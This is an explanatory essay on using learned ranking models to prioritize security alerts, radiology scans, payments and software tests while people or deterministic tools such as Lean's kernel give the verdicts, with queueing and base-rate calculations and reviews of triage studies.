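# Using learned models to prioritize checks while people and deterministic tools give the verdicts

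## The difference between ranking checks and deciding them

Prioritized checking divides oversight work between a learned model and a slower checker that people trust more. A learned model is a program that gets its behavior from data instead of hand-written rules. It estimates which items most need checking, and then a person or a fixed-rule tool checks them and decides the result. Software companies use such models to choose which tests to run first, security teams to sort alerts, hospitals to move urgent scans up the reading list, and tax authorities to pick returns for audit. People have recently started to check the output of AI systems in the same way. The approach is appealing because a model can score every item when people can't read them all, and its mistakes should do limited harm if it never makes the final decision. The amount of harm depends largely on what happens to the items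 that nobody checks.

Take a company whose monitoring software raises 10,000 security alerts a day, for events such as a login from an unexpected country or a program that opens hundreds of files in a minute. Real attacks cause 20 of them. The company's analysts have time to inspect 500. (The figures are illustrative.)

Each alert is an *item*, one thing that somebody could check. In other settings an item might be a software test, a scan, a tax return or an AI system's answer. A *ranking model* gives every item a *score*, and the scores determine the order in which analysts inspect items, or which ones they inspect at all. The 500 inspections are the *inspection budget*, which a team could also count in hours. A *verdict* is the finding that settles an item, such as attack or benign, or pass or fail. Here analysts give the verdicts. In other settings they come from a *deterministic verifier*,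 a tool that applies fixed rules and always gives the same verdict on the same input. A proof checker, which tests each step of a formal mathematical proof, is one of the purest examples. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are really faulty or malicious, here 20 in 10,000, or 0.2%. An analyst who picked 500 alerts at random would find one attack on an average day.

Nobody inspects the remaining 9,500 alerts, so the login goes through or the program keeps running as if nothing were wrong. This is the *default outcome*, the treatment an item receives when nobody inspects it. It is usually lenient, but it can be strict. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), an audit of a well-known set of very hard exam questions for AI, a question is included only after experts judge the problem and its answer sound, so a question that no expert reaches stays out. The security team could hardly use a strict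 default, because it would block 9,500 events a day, nearly all of them somebody's ordinary work.

### Why a score can sort without being right

Ranking checks is less demanding for a model than deciding them. In *Look Here, Then Decide*, De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to help search thousands of open-source projects for memory errors, flaws that let a program read or write where it shouldn't. They distinguish classification, which labels everything with a score above a threshold as positive, from ranking, which only puts the high scores first.

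In one evaluation, a model's average stated probability was 0.35 when the true rate was 0.005, which is 70 times too high. An average of 0.35 over 10,000 alerts would imply 3,500 attacks on a day with 20. Dividing every score by 70, however, would not change their order. Results at a fixed threshold also depended on the software set-up. With a cutoff of 0.5, the same model on the same functions caught 20% of the vulnerable ones under one set-up and 15% under another, while its ability to rank vulnerable functions above harmless ones hardly changed.

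De Wachter and colleagues' rule is "Scores must rank, not decide." Nothing counts as a finding in their system until a test program reproduces the crash, and a person signs off before anyone reports it to the software's maintainers. The rule is harder to follow than it sounds. For part of the project, their own queues dropped every function that scored below 0.27 on whether it handled untrusted data, and some queues kept that cutoff to the end.

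### Five degrees of authority

"The model only prioritizes" can describe quite different arrangements. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what happens to a real attack that the model wrongly scores low.

| Degree | What the model does with the 10,000 alerts | Who settles an attack with a wrongly low score | Does "never rule" allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering | Sorts a queue that analysts will read to the end | An analyst, later | Yes |
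| Selecting | Picks the 500 alerts that analysts read | Nobody; the default outcome applies | In wording, but often not in effect |
| Escalating | Sends alerts to a stricter review and can clear none | Whoever would have handled it without the model | Yes |
| Closing | Marks easy alerts as benign and leaves analysts the rest | The model | No |
| Deciding | Gives every verdict | The model | No |

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses a different scale for teams that monitor company networks, with five levels adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. It classes alert prioritization as decision support at Level 1, one step above fully manual work. That seems right for a model that only orders alerts, but a model that selects alerts would be at the same level and has much more power.

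### When the budget runs out

Ordering and selecting look identical on the analyst's screen because both produce a list with the most suspicious alerts at the top. A ranking only orders the alerts if the team can inspect them as fast as they arrive. Otherwise, it also selects which ones get inspected. Suppose the team could inspect all 10,000 alerts in a day, about 417 an hour around the clock. An analyst would still inspect an attack that the model ranked last, but only after a day's delay.

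With 500 inspections a day, the team is 9,500 alerts behind by the first evening. Keeping those alerts in the queue doesn't help, because another 10,000 arrive each day. If they resemble the first day's, about 500 of them will outrank everything left over, so the team will never inspect the low-scoring attack.

Suppose the model is good and places 16 of the 20 attacks among the 500, compared with one for random selection. The other four are treated as if an analyst had marked them "benign", but no analyst looked at them, and no reason or name is recorded. Unless a breach comes to light, the team will learn of these attacks only if it also inspects some low-scoring alerts at random. The model's scores have therefore determined which alerts are treated as benign by default, without anyone giving that verdict.

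American medical regulation has a clear example of software that ranks checks without deciding them. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) covers programs that notify clinicians when a scan may show something urgent. By definition, such a program "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care remains the default for every patient. The FDA still lists delay as a risk, both for patients whose urgent scans the software misses and for patients whose scans are read later because it flagged someone else's.

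Ranking a check low can do serious harm by delaying it. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates several AI triage devices sharing one reading queue, and its results suggest delays for patients with urgent conditions that the devices were not built to find. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a cap on waiting time for critical X-rays that a model overlooks and sends to the end of the list. A cap limits the longest wait, but only where there is enough capacity to honor it. Delay does little damage when the harm develops slowly, but an intruder may need only an hour to copy a customer database, and an analyst who looks the next morning is too late to stop it.

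European regulators have run into the same problem in law. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on "high-risk" uses, such as assessing who qualifies for public benefits, but exempts systems that do only preparatory work. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't obtain that exemption simply by adding a human to the process. Preparatory functions linked to a high-risk system can qualify only if they are genuinely separable from it and their outputs do not materially influence how an authority examines an individual case. Splitting a system into modules that look harmless on their own doesn't help either, since the Commission would assess them together. Although the guidelines are still a draft for consultation, a system's influence on the case is a better guide to whether it is only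 ranking checks than who signed the verdict.

### A model that can only tighten

Escalation avoids much of this trouble by letting the model influence the outcome in only one direction. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogs thirteen ways to couple a language model with executable rules, including Fail-Safe Union, a detailed form of escalation.

Their example is a desk that releases bank payments. The designers first declare an order of outcomes, from loose to strict: release has rank 0, hold has rank 1 and block has rank 2. Fixed rules give one verdict from the structured fields. They block a payment to a blacklisted account, hold one above a set amount, and release the rest. A language model gives another verdict from the free-text purpose line, where a fraudster might write that the CEO has approved the transfer by phone and nobody should call back. The strictest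 verdict wins:

rank of outcome = max(rank from the rules, rank from the model)

So the model can turn a release into a hold, but never the reverse. If the call to the model fails, or the reply isn't one of the three permitted words, the program holds the payment. It also records which source set the outcome, so the clerk who picks up the payment can see why it was held.

Builders tend to make mistakes when a model gives no usable answer. Handschuh and colleagues describe one hackathon system that recorded an unreachable model as a "yes" and another that recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". Either mistake undoes the guarantee, because a model failure then counts as a pass.

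This pattern allows somewhat more than a strict reading of "never rule" does. In the example, the model may hold a payment, which leaves the verdict to a person, but it may also block one, which is itself a verdict. A designer who takes the principle seriously would let the model do no more than hold a payment.

The numbers for the pattern come from a hackathon entry that paid invoices. Handschuh and colleagues took them from the entry's result files without rerunning anything. Of 300 synthetic invoices that nobody should pay, the model alone paid 178, code checks alone paid 89, and the two together paid none. Together they held 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, against 2 for the model alone. The perfect score on bad invoices probably overstates how well the combination works. On a set that the entrants ran blind, before they added further checks, the model alone paid 337 of 600 bad invoices,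 the code checks 174, and the two together 29. That is still a good result. If the model and the code checks had missed invoices independently of each other, the combination would have paid about 98, so they seem to have caught different bad invoices.

Handschuh and colleagues recommend the pattern only where wrongly strict outcomes do far less harm than wrongly loose ones, the sources detect different things, and the cautious outcome isn't final. Their counterexample is a system that withholds an emergency call. They also warn that false alarms from every source add up. If the model escalates 100 extra alerts to the security team, which can review only 500, then 100 other alerts drop out and the model has in effect cleared them. An escalate-only model therefore needs its own review capacity, because otherwise it also determines which alerts are dropped.

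### The arguments for and against

A model that is usually right should still not give the verdicts, mainly because a high average score can hide a task it does badly. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), one model averaged 0.927 across all the office workflows in the test but scored 0.319 on reconciliation, the job of finding whether financial records agree and by how much. A manager who had seen only the average would have trusted the model with reconciliation. If people or deterministic tools give the verdict, nobody has to know in advance where the model is weak, as long as the check takes place.

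A verdict must also be open to question. A developer whose code fails a test can see the input that broke it and run the test again. A score of 0.83 provides no comparable evidence. One of Handschuh and colleagues' ground rules is that a system should accept a statement on evidence that rules can check, such as a quotation that occurs in the source, and should store the model's confidence only as a number. An analyst's verdict is less repeatable than a test's, but the analyst can give reasons that a colleague can dispute.

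Attackers can also influence an alert's score if the model reads text they wrote, such as file names and email subject lines. Reserving the verdict for analysts protects only the alerts that reach them. An attacker who can push an alert from place 400 to place 4,000 may therefore avoid review without having the alert marked benign.

The main objection to barring models from closing cases is that people have limited time to check them. Ten analysts working eight hours have 4,800 minutes in total, or less than ten minutes for each of 500 alerts, and obvious false alarms take up time they need for subtle attacks. In *The Checking Problem*, the quantity that matters commercially is the share of output that a human must still inspect. A strict ban keeps that share high, and where every item needs a verdict, as with insurance claims, it creates a waiting list. This is the argument for two-threshold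 policies, in which the model decides the clear cases at both ends of the ranking and leaves the middle to people.

A ban on model verdicts may help less than expected when items can go without a verdict. The same four attacks get through whether a model closes 9,500 alerts as benign or leaves them unread. Closing the alerts gives each one a label that someone can audit, though the label can also do harm if a later investigator trusts it and doesn't look. Easy cases can also be automated without letting a model close them. In another of the patterns that Handschuh and colleagues describe, fixed rules settle the cases they cover, and everything else goes to a person with the model's assessment as an advisory note.

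The other objection is that the people and tools trusted to give the verdicts also make mistakes. Tired analysts dismiss real attacks. A deterministic verifier repeats its errors consistently and tests only what its rules describe. Handschuh and colleagues report that, in their own measurements, a small model extracting facts from documents scored 60% alone and 45% under the rules, because a strict quotation check threw out correct values. On a clean review of five documents, a stronger model working alone was right in all 12 runs, at 0.28 cents a run against 0.72 for the combined system. These small tests used easy material and measured accuracy and cost, not what happens when somebody tries to fool the model. They still show that an extra check can make results worse, so a team has to measure the check as well as the model.

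## What a ranked queue gains and what it costs

The benefit of a ranking depends on how much the security team can inspect. If the team can inspect only a fixed number of items, a good ranking helps it find more of the attacks, but those with low scores get the default outcome without inspection. If analysts work through the whole queue, a good ranking gets them to most attacks sooner, but an attack with a low score usually waits longer than it would have without a model.

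### Finding more problems with the same budget

The natural measure for a fixed budget is *recall at budget*, the share of all real problems that are among the items inspected. A model that puts 16 of the 20 attacks in the top 500 has a recall at budget of 80%. Random selection has an expected recall equal to the share of items inspected, here 5%. Inspectors who follow the model's ranking therefore find 16 times as many attacks in the same day as they would, on average, with random selection.

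Most of that work still goes on false alarms. Of the 500 alerts the analysts open, 484 are harmless, about 30 for every attack. The 80% recall also depends on how many alerts the team can open. The same model would have a lower recall if the team could open only 100, so a vendor's recall figure means little without the number of inspections behind it. The 80% also holds only if analysts recognize every attack they open. If they dismissed a quarter of them, they would catch 12 attacks instead of 16.

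Accuracy, the share of items a model labels correctly, is a poor substitute because a program that finds no attacks can score higher than the good model. A program that labels every alert benign is 99.8% accurate. If we treat the good model's top 500 alerts as its "attack" labels, it mislabels 484 harmless alerts and misses four attacks, which gives an accuracy of 95.1%.

People make a related mistake about alarms. Imagine a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events. An alarm from it sounds like near-proof of an attack. But the 20 attacks produce about 20 alarms and the 9,980 harmless events produce about 100, so only one alarm in six is genuine. Overlooking how rare the real thing is goes by the name of the *base-rate fallacy*. The correct figure comes from Bayes' rule:

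share of alarms that are real = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks the detector catches, and f is the share of harmless events it wrongly flags. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses this reasoning to argue that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how well an intrusion detector can perform. In the example, raising d from 99% to 100% leaves the share of alarms that are genuine at about one in six, while cutting f from 1% to 0.1% raises it to two in three.

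This arithmetic also applies to a ranking, although the inspection budget leaves room for more false alarms. The top 500 can hold the 16 attacks the model finds and 484 of the 9,980 harmless alerts, which is a false alarm rate of nearly 5%. Suppose the company installs more sensors and gets 100,000 alerts a day, with the same 20 attacks and the same 500 inspections. To keep its recall at 80%, the model can then put only about 0.5% of harmless alerts in the top 500, a tenth of the earlier rate.

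### Waiting times when the team can check everything

Suppose a single reader checks every item, taking 10 minutes each on average. The *load*, written ρ, is the share of the reader's time that the incoming work needs. At ρ = 0.9 the reader has a tenth of the day to spare, but a queue still forms because items arrive at random, sometimes several at once.

If the reader takes items in order of arrival, the average wait before a check begins is W0/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of time the reader is busy and W0 is the average time a new item waits for the reader to finish any check already in progress. The textbook case assumes exponential checking times, with many short checks and a few very long ones, which makes W0 equal to ρ times the average check. With ρ = 0.9 and an average check of 10 minutes, the wait is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times the average check, or 90 minutes.

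Now let a model flag some items, and let the reader take those first, without breaking off a check in progress. If the flagged items account for a load of ρh, the average waits become:

flagged: W0 / (1 − ρh)

unflagged: W0 / ((1 − ρh)(1 − ρ))

With ρh = 0.2, a flagged item waits for the length of 1.125 checks, or about 11 minutes. An unflagged item waits for the length of 11.25 checks, or nearly two hours, because flagged items that arrive after it are checked first.

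The average wait over all items is still 90 minutes. Ranking shifts waiting time from some items to others, and it lowers the total only if the items at the front are also quick to check. A real problem that the model fails to flag therefore waits 25% longer than it would without the model. The wait for unflagged items always increases by a factor of 1/(1 − ρh), so it grows with the amount of work the model flags.

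Ranking can still greatly shorten the average wait for real problems. If the model flags 80% of them, their average wait falls from 90 minutes to 31.5, and more than two-thirds of the remaining waiting time comes from the fifth that it misses. Even a much less accurate model would help. The model in this example flags 22% of all items, and flagging that many at random would catch about 22% of the real problems, so the model shortens the average wait as long as it catches more than that.

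Many systems sort the whole list by score instead of splitting it in two, which makes the items at the bottom wait much longer. The last item waits W0/(1 − ρ)², which is the time taken by 90 checks, or 15 hours. *Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* caps waiting times to prevent such delays.

| Arrangement at a load of 0.9 | Wait for a real problem with a high score | Wait for a real problem with a low score | Wait for the average item |
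|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 90 min | 90 min | 90 min |
| Flagged items first | 11 min | 113 min | 90 min |
| Full sort by score (top and bottom of the list) | 9 min | 900 min | 90 min |
| Order of arrival, reader 10% faster | 41 min | 41 min | 41 min |

The last row is easy to overlook when someone proposes a ranking model. Near full load, a little extra capacity greatly shortens waits, and it helps every item, including those a model would miss. In this example, a model that flags the same amount of work must catch about 71% of real problems to shorten their average wait as much as a 10% faster reader would.

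### Triage software in radiology

Radiology is a good place to test the theory, because a radiologist eventually reads every scan. American rules give triage software its own device class, 21 CFR 892.2080, which grew out of a 2017 application from Viz.ai. The FDA definition bans removing cases from the queue and excludes software that marks or highlights a location in the image. According to FDA's *Product Classification* entry, the device's image analysis provides only triage and notification. Manufacturers have to show that the triage is effective, for instance that clinicians get to urgent images sooner.

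The class is still growing. *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reports the clearance of a product that looks for nine conditions at once, including bowel perforation and a collapsed lung. Broad products like this could save more patients from a long wait, but they will probably also flag more scans, and priority shortens the wait less when more scans have it. If the flagged load in the example rose from 0.2 to 0.6, flagged scans would wait about 23 minutes, twice as long as before, and unflagged scans would wait nearly four hours.

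FDA researchers worked out the queueing theory for this software in more detail in *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023). They assume that a radiologist interrupts an ordinary scan when a flagged one arrives. In their main example, one radiologist takes 10 minutes per scan, a tenth of patients have the disease, and the software catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 12% of the others. If the radiologist is busy 80% of the time, the software saves patients with the disease about 36 minutes on average. Elsewhere the paper gives the saving at that workload as about an hour, which can't be right, since the average wait without the software is only 40 minutes. On the same assumptions, a patient whom the software misses would wait about 50 minutes. If the radiologist is busy only 30% of the time, the average saving drops to a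 few minutes, because hardly anyone is waiting.

The same group then tested the theory at an academic medical center. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) covers 11,252 chest CT scans from before and after the center introduced triage software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. During working hours, the average time from scan to first report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

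Their queueing model had predicted savings of 29.6 minutes in working hours and 2.1 minutes otherwise. The savings differ because the load was higher in working hours. Scans of all kinds arrived every 2.2 minutes then and every 3.2 minutes otherwise. With three radiologists taking about six minutes per scan, the loads were roughly 0.95 and 0.64.

The agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the records didn't show how many radiologists were on duty and the department estimated three or four. The prediction fits if there were three, but with four the model predicts almost no saving in working hours either. The researchers also had to discard 5,327 scans, about a third of the original set, because the scan was recorded as finishing after its report. Still, the sensitivity to staffing is a useful result, because it means one more radiologist would have removed most of the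 software's benefit.

### Why the trials disagree

Load also helps explain the mixed results for software that flags bleeding in the brain. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a prospective study by Savage and colleagues of 9,954 head scans at one center. Enesco's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* gives the average report time for scans with a bleed as 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues compared 4,450 scans from before and after a hospital added such software to its emergency workflow. Report times were again similar, at 60 and 63 minutes, but AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* reports that the time until radiologists communicated a bleed fell from 70 to 63 minutes.

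*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology*, a review, describes a more favorable before-and-after study by Davis and colleagues. Report times fell from 67 to 59 minutes, and patients' stays fell from 471 to 425 minutes. Something else probably changed as well, since a report that arrives eight minutes earlier seems unlikely to shorten a stay by 46 minutes.

*Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* breaks down the delays by where patients came from. In the emergency department, radiologists opened flagged scans after a median of 14 minutes and unflagged ones after 16. For outpatients, the medians were 35 and 326 minutes. Emergency scans were already near the front of the queue, so a flag could hardly move them up, while an outpatient scan might otherwise have waited for most of a working day. Only 39 outpatient scans were flagged, and the study compares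 flagged with unflagged patients rather than the same queue with and without the software, but the pattern is consistent with the formulas.

Results also vary for clots that doctors find by accident on scans ordered for other reasons. Thompson and colleagues review one earlier study in which the median report time for such clots fell from 7,772 minutes (more than five days) to 148, and another that found no significant change. The software can help a lot when an urgent scan would otherwise wait in a slow routine queue, but whether the scan would wait there depends on the hospital.

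A large improvement can also come from something other than the ranking. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and later with an AI-sorted list. The average turnaround, measured from the start of a reading session, fell from 876 to 82 minutes. However, for the second reading the radiologists also had a tool that drafted the reports, and the median time they spent on each X-ray fell from two minutes to about half a minute.

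The results for normal X-rays suggest that little of this improvement came from the order. Sorting sends normal X-rays to the back of the queue, so on its own it should have increased their turnaround time. But their turnaround time fell by 89%, almost as much as the 94% for critical ones. Most of the improvement must have come from faster reading or other differences between the sessions.

### From an earlier report to an earlier treatment

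A faster report helps only if someone acts on it sooner. Thompson and colleagues (2023) convert minutes saved into reduced disability after a stroke, using the finding that 3.9% of stroke patients have less disability for every 15 minutes earlier that treatment starts. This assumes that every minute saved in the reading queue makes treatment start a minute earlier.

The largest randomized test, which studied a different disease, lung cancer, found no such benefit. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analyzed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested from five English hospital trusts. Only on randomly chosen days, the software sent alerts about suspicious X-rays to the worklist so that staff could report them immediately. The people reading the X-rays could see the software's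 findings every day, so the trial isolates the effect of the order in which X-rays were read.

With prioritization, the median time to a report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but the median time to a follow-up CT scan was 53 days in both groups. For the 558 patients with lung cancer, the median time to diagnosis was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, and neither time to treatment nor cancer stage differed significantly. A modest benefit is still possible, since the margin of error includes a diagnosis time about 17% shorter. Woznitza and colleagues nevertheless recommend leaving worklist prioritization out of such deployments, which seems reasonable given its cost and these results.

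The likely reason is that the rest of the process didn't speed up. A report that comes after 34 hours instead of 47 still comes after the patient has gone home, and in England the typical wait for a chest CT was about 15 days. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier trial that used no ranking model. It changed both when X-rays were read and what happened next. A radiographer reported each X-ray immediately, and patients with suspicious results could have a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, though the trial had only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

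The reader's verdict was also associated with a much larger difference in time to diagnosis than the reading order was. Patients with cancer were diagnosed after a median of 38 days when both the software and the reader found the X-ray abnormal. The median was 106 days for the 53 patients whose X-rays the software flagged but the reader reported as normal. Some of those tumors were presumably harder to see or at an earlier stage, so the gap overstates the delay caused by the verdict. Still, reading an X-ray first does the patient little good if the reader then reports it as normal.

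Stroke care is more promising because a treatment team is standing by. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review, cites a study in which software for detecting blocked brain arteries was associated with notifying the team 22 minutes sooner and starting the procedure to reach the blockage 23 minutes sooner, so almost none of the time saved was lost before treatment.

*The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* compared 587 patients with brain bleeds at one trauma center, from the year before and the year after it introduced detection software. Deaths within 30 days fell from 27.7% to 17.5%. The comparison can't separate the software's effect from everything else that changed in the care of these patients between the two years. It would also be surprising if the software alone caused the drop, because report times for these scans barely changed in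 several other hospitals.

### What a ranking has to beat

The benefit of a ranking depends on what the team would otherwise do. Any model with some information about the alerts should beat the 5% recall of random selection, so a vendor who compares a product with random selection hasn't shown much. However, random selection gives every alert a chance of being inspected. If an intruder sets off one alert a day and the model always scores it low, the analysts never see it. With 500 random inspections a day, they would have a 79% chance of opening at least one of those alerts within a month.

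Checking alerts in order of arrival is a sensible alternative to a ranked queue when the team can check all of them. The average wait is the same as in random order, extreme delays are fewer, and nobody has to maintain a model. It makes little sense when the team can check only a small share of the alerts. A team that started at midnight with a limit of 500 would reach it at about 1:12 a.m. and check nothing for the rest of the day.

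A serious alternative to the model is a simple hand-written rule, such as opening alerts from servers that hold customer data first. Suppose that rule finds 12 of the 20 attacks. The model finds 16, so its gain is four extra attacks a day instead of 15, and the company has to weigh that gain against the money and time spent building the model, retraining it and explaining its mistakes. On some security queues, simple rules have done better than learned models.

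Hospitals have long had such rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Radiology* notes that the referring physician's priority usually sets the order of scans, and that it doesn't always match what the scan shows. A model can improve on the physician's priority because it analyzes the image, which the physician hasn't seen when requesting the scan. The Singapore study couldn't measure that improvement because the department had been reading its X-rays in order of arrival. A fairer test would order the comparison group's scans by the physician's priorities, give both groups the same number of radiologists, and measure how long patients with the disease wait for treatment.

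## Software tests and proof checkers: the tool gives the verdict

A radiologist can overlook a tumor in the first scan on the list, even if a model sorted the list well. Mathematicians have a far more reliable checker in Lean, a programming language in which a proof spells out every step in enough detail for a computer to check. Lean's *kernel*, a small fixed program, makes the final check by testing each step against the rules of logic. It rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, no matter who or what wrote the proof.

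A learned model can help find such a proof. At each point there may be thousands of possible next steps, such as applying a known theorem or splitting the problem into cases. The model scores them, a search program tries the most promising ones first, and the kernel checks any complete proof the search finds. If the scores are bad, the search wastes time on dead ends and may never find a proof that exists. But bad scores can't make a false theorem pass, as long as the kernel is *sound*, meaning it never accepts an invalid proof. Missing a theorem is also safer than missing an alert, because a theorem the search never reaches stays unproved, while an alert nobody opens is treated as harmless.

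AI models now also write entire proofs. In Tau Ceti, a project described on Lean's website, people plan a library of formal mathematics, AI systems write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs. The AI does much more here than rank possible steps, but the kernel still gives the verdict, using the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Researchers also use Lean for some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that the company formulated its results fully in Lean.

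People still have to check that the formal theorem means what they think it means, but this is much less work than reading the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts can examine that statement and its definitions without reading any proofs.

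A proof about software guarantees only the property it states, for the inputs it covers. Suppose a proof shows that a program for opening image files can't crash with a memory error on any file up to one megabyte. That is a strong guarantee, because ordinary testing could never try every such file. But it doesn't cover larger files, and the program could still display the wrong picture.

Sometimes the proof covers a model of the software rather than the software people run. Lean's website also describes how Amazon's cloud business checks Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. The engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar written in Lean, then test whether the production code behaves like the model. The guarantee for customers therefore depends on the tests as well as the proof.

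### What happens to a code change

A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. It covers only the inputs somebody thought to try, but it takes much less work to write than a proof. A large company may have thousands of tests. Developers rerun old tests after each change to catch *regressions*, features that used to work and no longer do. Under *continuous integration*, they merge small changes into the shared code many times a day, and a server tests the changes automatically.

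Running every test for every change takes a lot of computing time. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) studies BMW's self-driving software, which has about 6,000 tests that would take several hours to run one after another. Developers recorded about 34,000 changes to the software in 90 days, or nearly 380 a day.

A ranking model for tests works roughly as follows. When a developer submits a change, a program computes *features* for each test, which are numbers that might help predict whether it will fail. Some describe the change, such as how many lines it adds. Others describe the test's history, such as how often it failed in the last week, or its relation to the change, such as how many words the test file shares with the new code. The model turns these features into a score, and the server runs the tests from the highest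 score down. A low score can delay a test or keep it from running, but it can't change the result of a test that runs.

*Test prioritization* changes only the order in which tests run, so a failure in a low-ranked test still shows up, but later. Some teams stop at the first failure, which leaves the remaining tests without a verdict. This does little harm, because the developer already knows that the change needs fixing.

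*Test selection* runs only some of the tests. The server treats the rest as if they had passed, so a fault that only a skipped test would reveal gets through. Companies accept this risk because only selection saves much computing time. Most changes are good, and confirming that a good change passes all 6,000 tests requires running all 6,000, whatever their order.

### Scoring an order of tests

Researchers usually measure an order by its *average percentage of faults detected*, or APFD:

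APFD = 1 − (TF1 + … + TFm)/(nm) + 1/(2n)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of faults, and TF1 is the position of the first test that reveals fault 1, and so on up to fault m. Suppose there are five tests and two faults. If the first test reveals one fault and the fourth test reveals the other, the score is 1 − 5/10 + 1/10 = 0.6. If the first two tests reveal one fault each, the score is 1 − 3/10 + 1/10 = 0.8.

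The second order is the best possible when each fault needs its own test, so even a perfect order of a small suite can score well below 1. When exactly one test reveals each fault, random orders average 0.5. In a large suite, 1 minus the APFD is close to the share of tests the server runs before it reaches an average fault. A score of 0.9 means the server reaches an average fault about a tenth of the way through the suite.

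APFD has two weaknesses that affect the results below. It ignores how long tests take, so starting with a three-hour test lowers the score no more than starting with a three-second test. It also assumes that every test eventually runs. For selection, where some tests never run, *Reinforcement Learning for Automatic Test Case Prioritization and Selection in Continuous Integration* (Spieker, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2017) used a normalized version that replaces the 1 at the start of the formula with the share of failing tests that ran, and scales the last term by the same share. A selection that skips half of the failing tests can't score above 0.5, however well it orders the rest.

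### Early systems at ABB and Facebook

Spieker and colleagues were among the first to have a program learn the order of tests as it ran them. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives. A small neural network gave each test a priority based on the test's usual duration, the time of its last run and its last four verdicts. The server ran the highest-priority tests first and stopped after half the time the full suite would need. The program received a reward for each failing test that ran.

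The evaluation used past test results from ABB, which makes industrial robots, and from Google. On one of the ABB data sets, the method needed about 60 rounds of testing, or two months at one round a day, to match simple rules such as running recently failed tests first. After that, it did about as well as the rules or somewhat better. Matching simple rules is a modest result, though the method started with no knowledge of the tests. It also could not learn from failures it missed, because a test that doesn't run has no verdict.

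By 2018 Facebook was using a learned model in production to choose which tests to run on each change. The system halved the computing cost of testing and still reported over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes to developers. The second figure is higher because one fault often breaks several tests. If a change breaks four tests and the server runs only three of them, it misses one failure, but the developer still learns that the change is faulty.

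Even that one change went through the other tests later, since every change is tested exhaustively before it reaches production, according to Facebook's account of the system. The selection determined which faults got into the shared code, where they could disrupt colleagues' work, but not which software reached users.

### Learning without past failures

Facebook's model learned from a large archive of past test results. Many companies have no such archive, or delete results after a week or two. Jungwirth and colleagues looked for a substitute in the record of code changes, which nearly every software project keeps. When developers change code, they often edit its tests at the same time. If a payment form's code and a particular test have repeatedly changed together, that test is probably worth running the next time somebody edits the form.

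The researchers therefore trained a model to predict which tests developers would edit alongside a given change, and used its scores to rank tests by how likely they were to fail. Developers sometimes edit unrelated code and tests together, for instance when they rename something throughout the code. To see how common this was, the researchers read 50 changes from each project and rated how closely the code and tests were related and how focused the change was. They gave 88% of the changes at least 4 out of 5 on both.

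They compared this co-change model with two models trained on past failures and with several methods that involve no learning. The projects were BMW's self-driving software, Teamscale, a commercial tool for analyzing code quality, and GitLab, an open-source platform for software development. All the models trained on earlier test runs and had to rank tests for later ones. These are the average APFD scores:

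| How the order was made | BMW | Teamscale | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on past failures | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Same model without failure rates as features | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Co-change model | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Tests whose text resembles the changed code | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Recently failed tests first | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Tests that changed with this code before | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
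| Random order | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

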